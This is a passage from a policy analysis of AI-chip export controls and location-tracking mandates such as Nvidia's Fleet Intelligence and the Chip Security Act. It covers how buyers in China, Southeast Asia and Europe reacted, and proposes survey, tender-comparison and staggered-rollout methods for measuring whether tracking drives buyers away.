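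Politics also affects who appears on the list. Burga's list of riskier destinations includes India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand but leaves out Taiwan because it is a key strategic ally, though Taiwan has since had a smuggling case. The European Commission publicly objected when the diffusion rule put some members of the European Union in the middle group and exempted others. Buyers in the listed countries would have the same complaint about a location check, however little data it collected.

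Commerce could avoid some of this by publishing the criteria for adding and removing countries. A government could then get its companies off the list by improving its own enforcement. The June text lets Commerce vary requirements by region according to the risk of diversion, but does not require it to publish the criteria.

**Size of purchase.** An exemption for small orders would spare most universities and start-ups from the rules. At Burga's assumed price of about $25,000 a chip, a 200-chip allowance is worth $5 million and a 1,700-chip allowance $42.5 million. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would hold 592 chips at the usual eight per server. That is well above the lower allowance and, unless the chips were much more powerful than an H100, below the higher one.

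To obtain the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported, a smuggler would need 80 shell companies under the higher allowance and 680 under the lower one. Registering 680 companies might cost only a couple of million dollars, far less than the chips are worth. It would be harder to make them look like separate customers to manufacturers and distributors. To prevent this kind of smuggling, the allowance would have to apply to each ultimate owner, and BIS would need a register of sales that let it add up an owner's purchases from different sellers.

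**Type of buyer.** If officials could identify the companies least likely to divert chips, exempting them would cause the least disruption for the same verification value. The November rule uses the location of a company's headquarters as a shortcut, and the June text does much the same by favouring company statements from American firms. This has some basis, because a large American cloud company has a reputation to protect and American courts can easily reach it. But headquarters location is a poor guide to honesty. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, which is an American company.

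The shortcut also changes competition between cloud companies. If an American company and a Malaysian one run similar data centres in Johor, the American company can send Washington a statement, while the Malaysian one needs a licence and may have to accept inspections. Some customers would probably choose the American company to avoid delays. The Malaysian company can't remove this disadvantage by behaving well, so it has more reason to order some chips from Huawei.

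Officials could instead exempt any company that passes vetting, whatever its nationality. They would need to do the vetting themselves or send independent auditors rather than rely on Nvidia, whose partner programme included Megaspeed. Vetting every small neocloud would take BIS a long time. An allowance for small purchases would let it start with the largest buyers.

### Whether American data centres should face the same check

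Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three bills, described their aim as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States". The June text does not apply to chips inside the country, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence mandate covers only neoclouds outside it. Foreign buyers can reasonably ask why chips in the United States are exempt from a check that supporters call harmless.

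Checking chips in the United States would also help somewhat with verification. Huizenga's text requires the feature only for exports, so it would miss chips that a smuggler buys from an American dealer and ships under a false description without applying for a licence. If those chips had reported their location since their first sale, investigators might notice when they stopped responding in Texas.

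The United States probably hosts more than half of the world's AI computing power, so including it would at least double the number of chips to check. Most of the extra chips would belong to large cloud companies, which are unlikely to smuggle them and would lobby against the bill. Congress could start with the government's own computers. If the national laboratories of the US Department of Energy ran the same timing check and published the data it sent, a Malaysian ministry could see that American officials accepted the check on their own machines.

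## How buyers have reacted so far

China's government has discouraged purchases of American AI chips, partly by saying that outsiders could track them or shut them down. It raised this concern before any law required either feature. No cloud company in another country seems to have publicly refused Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool or cancelled an order over it. This is only weak evidence that they accept the tool, because Nvidia announced the worldwide requirement only on 30 November 2026, when many of the affected companies could not get its chips anyway.

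### The complaint about the H20

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed an export licence to sell the H20, the chip it had designed for China, and Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July the US government promised to lift the restriction. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

The regulator gave two reasons in a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over documents.

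The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Tom Cotton introduced in May. dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao* adds that Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, had said many existing chips, including Nvidia's, already contained the necessary technology. But the bill was not law, its text did not require a kill switch, and Nvidia denied that its chips had one. The proposal and its supporters' remarks were still enough to prompt the complaint. Nvidia probably could not have prevented it by changing the H20, because the regulator was partly objecting to what American politicians wanted future chips to do.

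Advice to Chinese buyers soon went beyond security. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with close links to the state broadcaster CCTV, urged consumers to avoid the H20. According to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, the account claimed that hardware backdoors could allow a remote shutdown, and that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. A company that followed the advice could have done so for any of these reasons, or simply because the account was close to the state. Nvidia seems to have expected demand to continue, since it had reportedly ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, in the week of the summons.

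### Two million orders and few deliveries

In December 2025 Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. Washington still had to license the exports, and Beijing could block the imports.

In January 2026, Chinese authorities told companies to pause imports of Nvidia's H200 chips in favour of domestic hardware, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). A week later they limited purchases to special circumstances, such as university research. One of Reuters' sources called the result "basically a ban for now". By then Chinese companies had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

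Those orders are the best evidence of what the companies themselves wanted. They had heard the regulator's warning about Nvidia less than six months earlier and still tried to buy almost three times as many chips as Nvidia had in stock. Buyers often order more than they need when they expect a shortage, but even half of those orders would have exceeded the stock. As with the American ban on Kaspersky, a government stopped customers who might otherwise have kept buying.

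Beijing then made some exceptions, allowing Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. Washington separately cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including the same three (Mediafax's *Reuters*). But in May, Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* still described Beijing as refusing to let its AI companies buy the H200. The New York Times reported in November that Nvidia was selling only small amounts because Beijing had been slow to approve purchases (The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026)).

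Nvidia's sales of data centre chips to China rose briefly and then stopped. In August the company put its revenue from Chinese data centres near zero, according to The Standard. In the quarter ending 25 October it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* put this at about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026)).

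At about $27,000 a chip, the price implied by the January orders, $2.4 billion buys roughly 90,000 H200s. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Reuters reported that about 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Those chips would be worth about $16 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the report overstated their number.

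*Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) notes that Kress did not explain the halt. Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET said that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia wanted to reassure American regulators, days after Jensen Huang resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The 25% American tariff on the chips probably contributed too. None of these explanations involves a security feature.

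### Why Beijing may have acted

The simplest explanation is that Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Officials gave that reason for the pause in January, and they had earlier considered requiring companies to buy a certain share of their chips from domestic manufacturers. In May Chinese customs reportedly banned the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Chinese AI developers had been using it in place of better chips. The Chip Security Act's June text would not cover a gaming card, so fear of the bill's location check probably did not cause that ban.

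Bargaining with Washington may explain some of the timing. Customs added the gaming card to its list on 15 May, while Trump was visiting China with Huang in his delegation. Some observers thought Beijing had kept the January limits vague to preserve its options in trade talks. In 2025 China was also pressing the United States to loosen export controls as part of a trade deal, while its regulator questioned the safety of the chips it could already buy.

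Real distrust is harder to rule out. A government that feared American access to its data would probably ask for the documents that the regulator requested. It would also be strictest with its most sensitive users. Allowing chips for university research fits that pattern, but approving them for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which hold data on hundreds of millions of people, does not.

Some of China's most sensitive institutions seem to have wanted American chips too. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners with a database of government purchases and found that at least 23 partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States has blacklisted over links to the Chinese military, including five of China's seven leading defence universities. In some tenders, buyers requested Nvidia chips by name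 or chips with matching specifications. However, many of the contracts must predate the H20 summons, and the records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products or that the suppliers delivered them.

In another sign of demand, the Israeli security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, Tom's Hardware reported. American rules bar their export to China. Nvidia did not expect to ship the B300 until late 2025, so the chips were probably installed after the regulator's warning. Lava could not find out where they were, and they may belong to one of China Telecom's customers.

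Support for domestic chipmakers best explains the timing of Beijing's actions, because those companies need protection most when American chips become available. Nvidia had sold the H20 in China before April 2025, apparently without a public summons. By July, when the regulator made its complaint, Cotton had introduced his bill and Washington had agreed to let sales resume. In January Beijing again acted within weeks of Washington allowing a chip, this time with no new American tracking proposal to explain it. Distrust may still have played a part, and the American proposals gave officials a security argument that they could make in public. Even so, the Chinese record contains little evidence of buyers choosing to leave, since the companies that gave up their orders were mostly obeying their own government.

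### What Southeast Asia objected to

The countries where Chinese companies rent computing power faced several changes in a single month.

| November 2026 | What changed | What it meant for a Malaysian neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the month | Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence a condition of partner status in the region | Accept the tool or lose preferred access to chips |
| Middle | Huang resigned, then returned 11 days later | Nvidia's policy towards the region became less predictable |
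| Middle | BIS announced licences for exports to five countries | New orders needed a licence |
| Late | Nvidia stopped server shipments to four countries | Existing orders did not arrive |
| 30 November | Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States | Accept the tool whatever its partner status |

The Financial Times reported Nvidia's shipment halt on 26 November. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. When Nvidia made its tool compulsory four days after the report, neoclouds in those countries had few pending deliveries they could refuse.

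Complaints from the region were about the licensing rule. An executive at one cloud provider told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, although companies had only 90 days to get one. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. After the rule came out, some bankers stopped providing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. Fleet Intelligence would not have helped Aolani much, because the rule concerns who rents the chips, not where they are.

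The governments mostly responded by offering more oversight in return for chips. Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, said that companies wanting to stay in the market must follow American rules. Singapore planned to negotiate trusted access for its companies, and Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-export them (The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*). Thailand has more than 60 data centres and about 30 more under construction, and Kirida warned that new ones might never be finished without American chips. A government that depends on American chips in this way will not say much against a tracking tool, even if it objects to it.

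Johari also urged Nvidia to disclose which businesses buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. His request suggests that Malaysia might accept tracking more readily if its own officials could see the results. The cloud companies might not agree, since this would reveal their purchases to two governments.

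Only one seller's reaction to Fleet Intelligence is on record in any detail, that of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server supplier with its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, its head of global sales, said the company would install the tool if that helped its customers get approved for chips. He was less happy about the licensing rule, which forced honest customers through another round of checks and which he feared would end up "vilifying an entire region".

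Rudometkin was describing a deal that Washington has not offered. He also speaks for an American company that depends on Nvidia for stock, so his willingness is weak evidence that a Malaysian neocloud would agree. But he conditionally accepted the location tool and objected to the country list outright, which fits the idea that some sellers mind tracking less than losing access.

In July 2025, when the US was considering restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, Pathom Indarodom, managing director of the Thai technology company SVOA, told the Bangkok Post that Thailand might have to turn to Chinese technology if it could not get Western technology (*Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*). This is the most direct public statement from the region about switching to Chinese suppliers, but he was talking about a ban on supply and did not mention tracking.

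### Europe, India and the stock market

Even less has been reported from allied countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) presented the requirement as an attempt to tighten control over Nvidia's distribution while protecting its foreign sales. TecnoAndroid reported that European cloud providers had questions about how the checks would work. Neither outlet reported that a European company had changed an order. No Indian cloud company's reaction has attracted much notice either, but most press coverage concerned Southeast Asia, so an objection from India or Europe would have been easier to miss.

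Investors reacted faster than buyers. Moran (2026) reports in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* that shares in IREN, an Australian neocloud, and Nebius, a Dutch one, rose about 9% after Nvidia's announcement, and concludes that investors were not worried. They may have been right, but they may also have expected customers to move to these companies from Southeast Asia, where shipments had stopped. Share prices reflect expected profits, and a company can be profitable while its engineers look for a supplier with less demanding requirements.

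A better early measure would be how many cloud companies have enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, and in which countries. For most of November, Southeast Asian neoclouds could still refuse the tool by giving up partner status, so the number that refused would show how many were willing to give up that status to avoid it. Nvidia has published only a worldwide count of GPUs.

### Why sales figures cannot answer the question

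While chips are scarce, a moderate loss of buyers would not show up in Nvidia's revenue. Suppose, hypothetically, that customers want 8 million of its AI chips in a year when it can make 5.9 million. If a tracking requirement sent a tenth of that demand elsewhere, customers would still want 7.2 million, and Nvidia would still sell every chip. More than a quarter of the demand would have to disappear before sales fell, and until then the only visible change would be a shorter queue for chips.

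Kress similarly argued that the licensing rule would not affect Nvidia's total revenue because of the backlog for newer chips. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the rule could cut the company's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year. A few orders cancelled over Fleet Intelligence would be hard to see next to a change of that size.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter before the requirement, up 103% from a year earlier. That rapid growth makes the quarter a poor baseline. The company expects $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, or $3.9 billion. Its sales of licensed Hopper chips to China in the previous quarter were smaller than that margin.

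Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that includes some sales to Taiwan and China. A fall in that figure could therefore come from Beijing's import limits, the halt in shipments or a loss of customers in Johor.

Public statements are no more reliable, because governments and companies have different reasons to speak up. A government that rejects a chip often announces it, as Beijing did. A company that installs the tool and keeps using the chips has no reason to tell anyone. A company that dislikes the tool may also keep quiet, since it could lose its place in the queue for chips by complaining. Its first move would probably be a small trial order from another supplier. The public record therefore overstates government refusals and misses both the companies that accept the tool and those that are quietly preparing to switch suppliers.

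Nobody has yet offered similar buyers different designs. Nvidia imposed one tool on all foreign neoclouds at once, with the same data collection and the same operator. Even if orders fell, it would be unclear from the sales figures whether buyers disliked the location check, the power readings or Nvidia receiving the data.

Europe may offer the least bad comparison. Nvidia has not stopped shipments there, and the November rule does not require a licence for every European order. Fleet Intelligence is compulsory for European neoclouds but not for telecoms companies or banks that buy the same chips. If neoclouds without Chinese tenants began to place more trial orders with other suppliers while the other buyers did not, the tool would be a likely cause. But neoclouds also borrow more heavily and grow faster, so something else, such as a rise in interest rates, could explain the difference.

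### Asking buyers to choose

A choice survey could compare designs that nobody has sold yet. Market researchers use the method to price new products. They show people pairs of offers that differ in several ways at once and work out from the choices how much each difference matters. For AI chips, a question might look like this:

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 chips | $42 million | $37 million |
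| Delivery | 3 months | 3 months |
| Location check | Timing check by a neutral operator | Timing check by the manufacturer |
| Remote disablement | None | Run licence, renewed every year |
| Firmware testing | Laboratory that the buyer's government chose | Laboratory that the manufacturer chose |

The person picks A, B or neither. A computer varies the features at random, so that over many questions each feature appears with every other. One of the offers should be a Huawei chip with no check, since the survey is meant to show when buyers would switch suppliers.

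The usual analysis gives each offer a score *V*, which falls as the price rises and changes with each feature. The share of people who choose A is

*e*^*V*(A) / (*e*^*V*(A) + *e*^*V*(B) + *e*^*V*(neither))

Suppose the answers showed that each extra $1 million in price lowers an offer's score by 0.1, and that a run licence lowers it by 0.6. The licence would then deter buyers as much as a $6 million price rise, or 15% on a $40 million order. If buyers had to choose between two otherwise identical offers, about 35% would choose the one with the licence. The $6 million would also be an estimate of the extra loss buyers expect from remote disablement, without anyone having to guess the probability of a cut-off.

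The survey could also test whether buyers object to the timing check or to the US government requiring it. All participants would read the same technical description, but half would be told that American law requires the check and half that the manufacturer includes it in the contract. If the first group demanded a bigger discount, the difference would be the cost of the legal mandate itself.

A common rule of thumb in market research is that a survey needs 500 × *c* / (*t* × *a*) participants, where *c* is the largest number of versions of any one feature, *t* the number of questions each person answers and *a* the number of offers in each question. With four versions, 12 questions and two offers, that is about 84 people. To compare neoclouds, telecoms companies, banks and public bodies, researchers would need that many from each group, or about 336 in all. Finding them may be the hardest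 part, because few people at each company decide which chips to buy. Researchers would also have to check that the companies are real. The United States approved New Matrix, a Chinese firm, to assemble Nvidia's chips into servers, and reporters found its listed address empty.

People may also answer strategically. A manager who expects Congress to read the results has reason to exaggerate objections, while one who fears that Nvidia will see them has reason to hide objections. Anonymous answers, collected by a university with no funding from chipmakers or governments, would help managers speak openly. To discourage exaggeration, the researchers could offer rental time on machines with different checks and then supply one of the choices each participant made. That would test what a company accepts when renting, which may differ from what it accepts when spending $40 million.

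### Comparing tenders before and after a mandate

Public tenders show what buyers asked for, and The Wire China's method of studying them would work in other countries with a few changes. Researchers would collect tenders for AI servers from universities, ministries and national computing centres, and record whether each names Nvidia, accepts an equivalent from another maker or forbids remote access. They would then compare tenders that a mandate covers with similar ones it does not, such as those for servers below its performance threshold.

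In an invented example, 10% of the covered tenders accept a non-American chip before the mandate and 18% after it. Among the others, the share rises from 9% to 14%. Huawei's improving chips, shortages and politics would affect both groups, so the 5-point rise in the second group is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and the mandate's effect is

(18 − 10) − (14 − 9) = 3 percentage points

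With 200 tenders in each group in each period, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 9 points. Detecting a 3-point effect reliably would take about 3,800, and most countries publish far fewer for AI servers. The method could therefore detect a large shift away from American chips but would miss a small one.

Nvidia's current requirement would also be hard to study by comparing tenders from before and after it, because neoclouds are private companies and rarely publish tenders. The Chip Security Act would cover public buyers as well. If it becomes law in December 2026, Commerce would have a year to write the final rules, which gives researchers most of 2027 to collect tenders from before the rules. They would need to start early, since buyers may change their tenders as soon as they see the draft rules.

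### A staggered start

Nvidia could run a cleaner test itself. It announced the requirement without a start date, so it could randomly choose half the neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence in, for example, January and have the rest install it in July. Licences, shortages and Huawei's prices would affect both halves alike, so any difference between them in those six months would come from the tool or from chance. Commerce could run a similar test under the Chip Security Act, because the June text lets it vary the required method by company. For example, it could require one group to use a timing check that reports only the country and another to use one that reports the exact site.

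The delay would give smugglers in the second half six more months without a check. Nvidia could reduce that risk by immediately enrolling companies that it or BIS already suspects. The results would then apply only to the remaining companies, but those are the honest buyers the policy should not drive away.

Researchers would have to measure more than completed purchases, since a company that wants Huawei's chips may not be able to get them. Requests for quotes, trial orders and engineers' time spent adapting software to other chips would show much earlier that a company intends to switch. Researchers would also need to find out whether companies that stopped ordering still operate. In April the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. The building's electricity use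 alone might not have shown this change.
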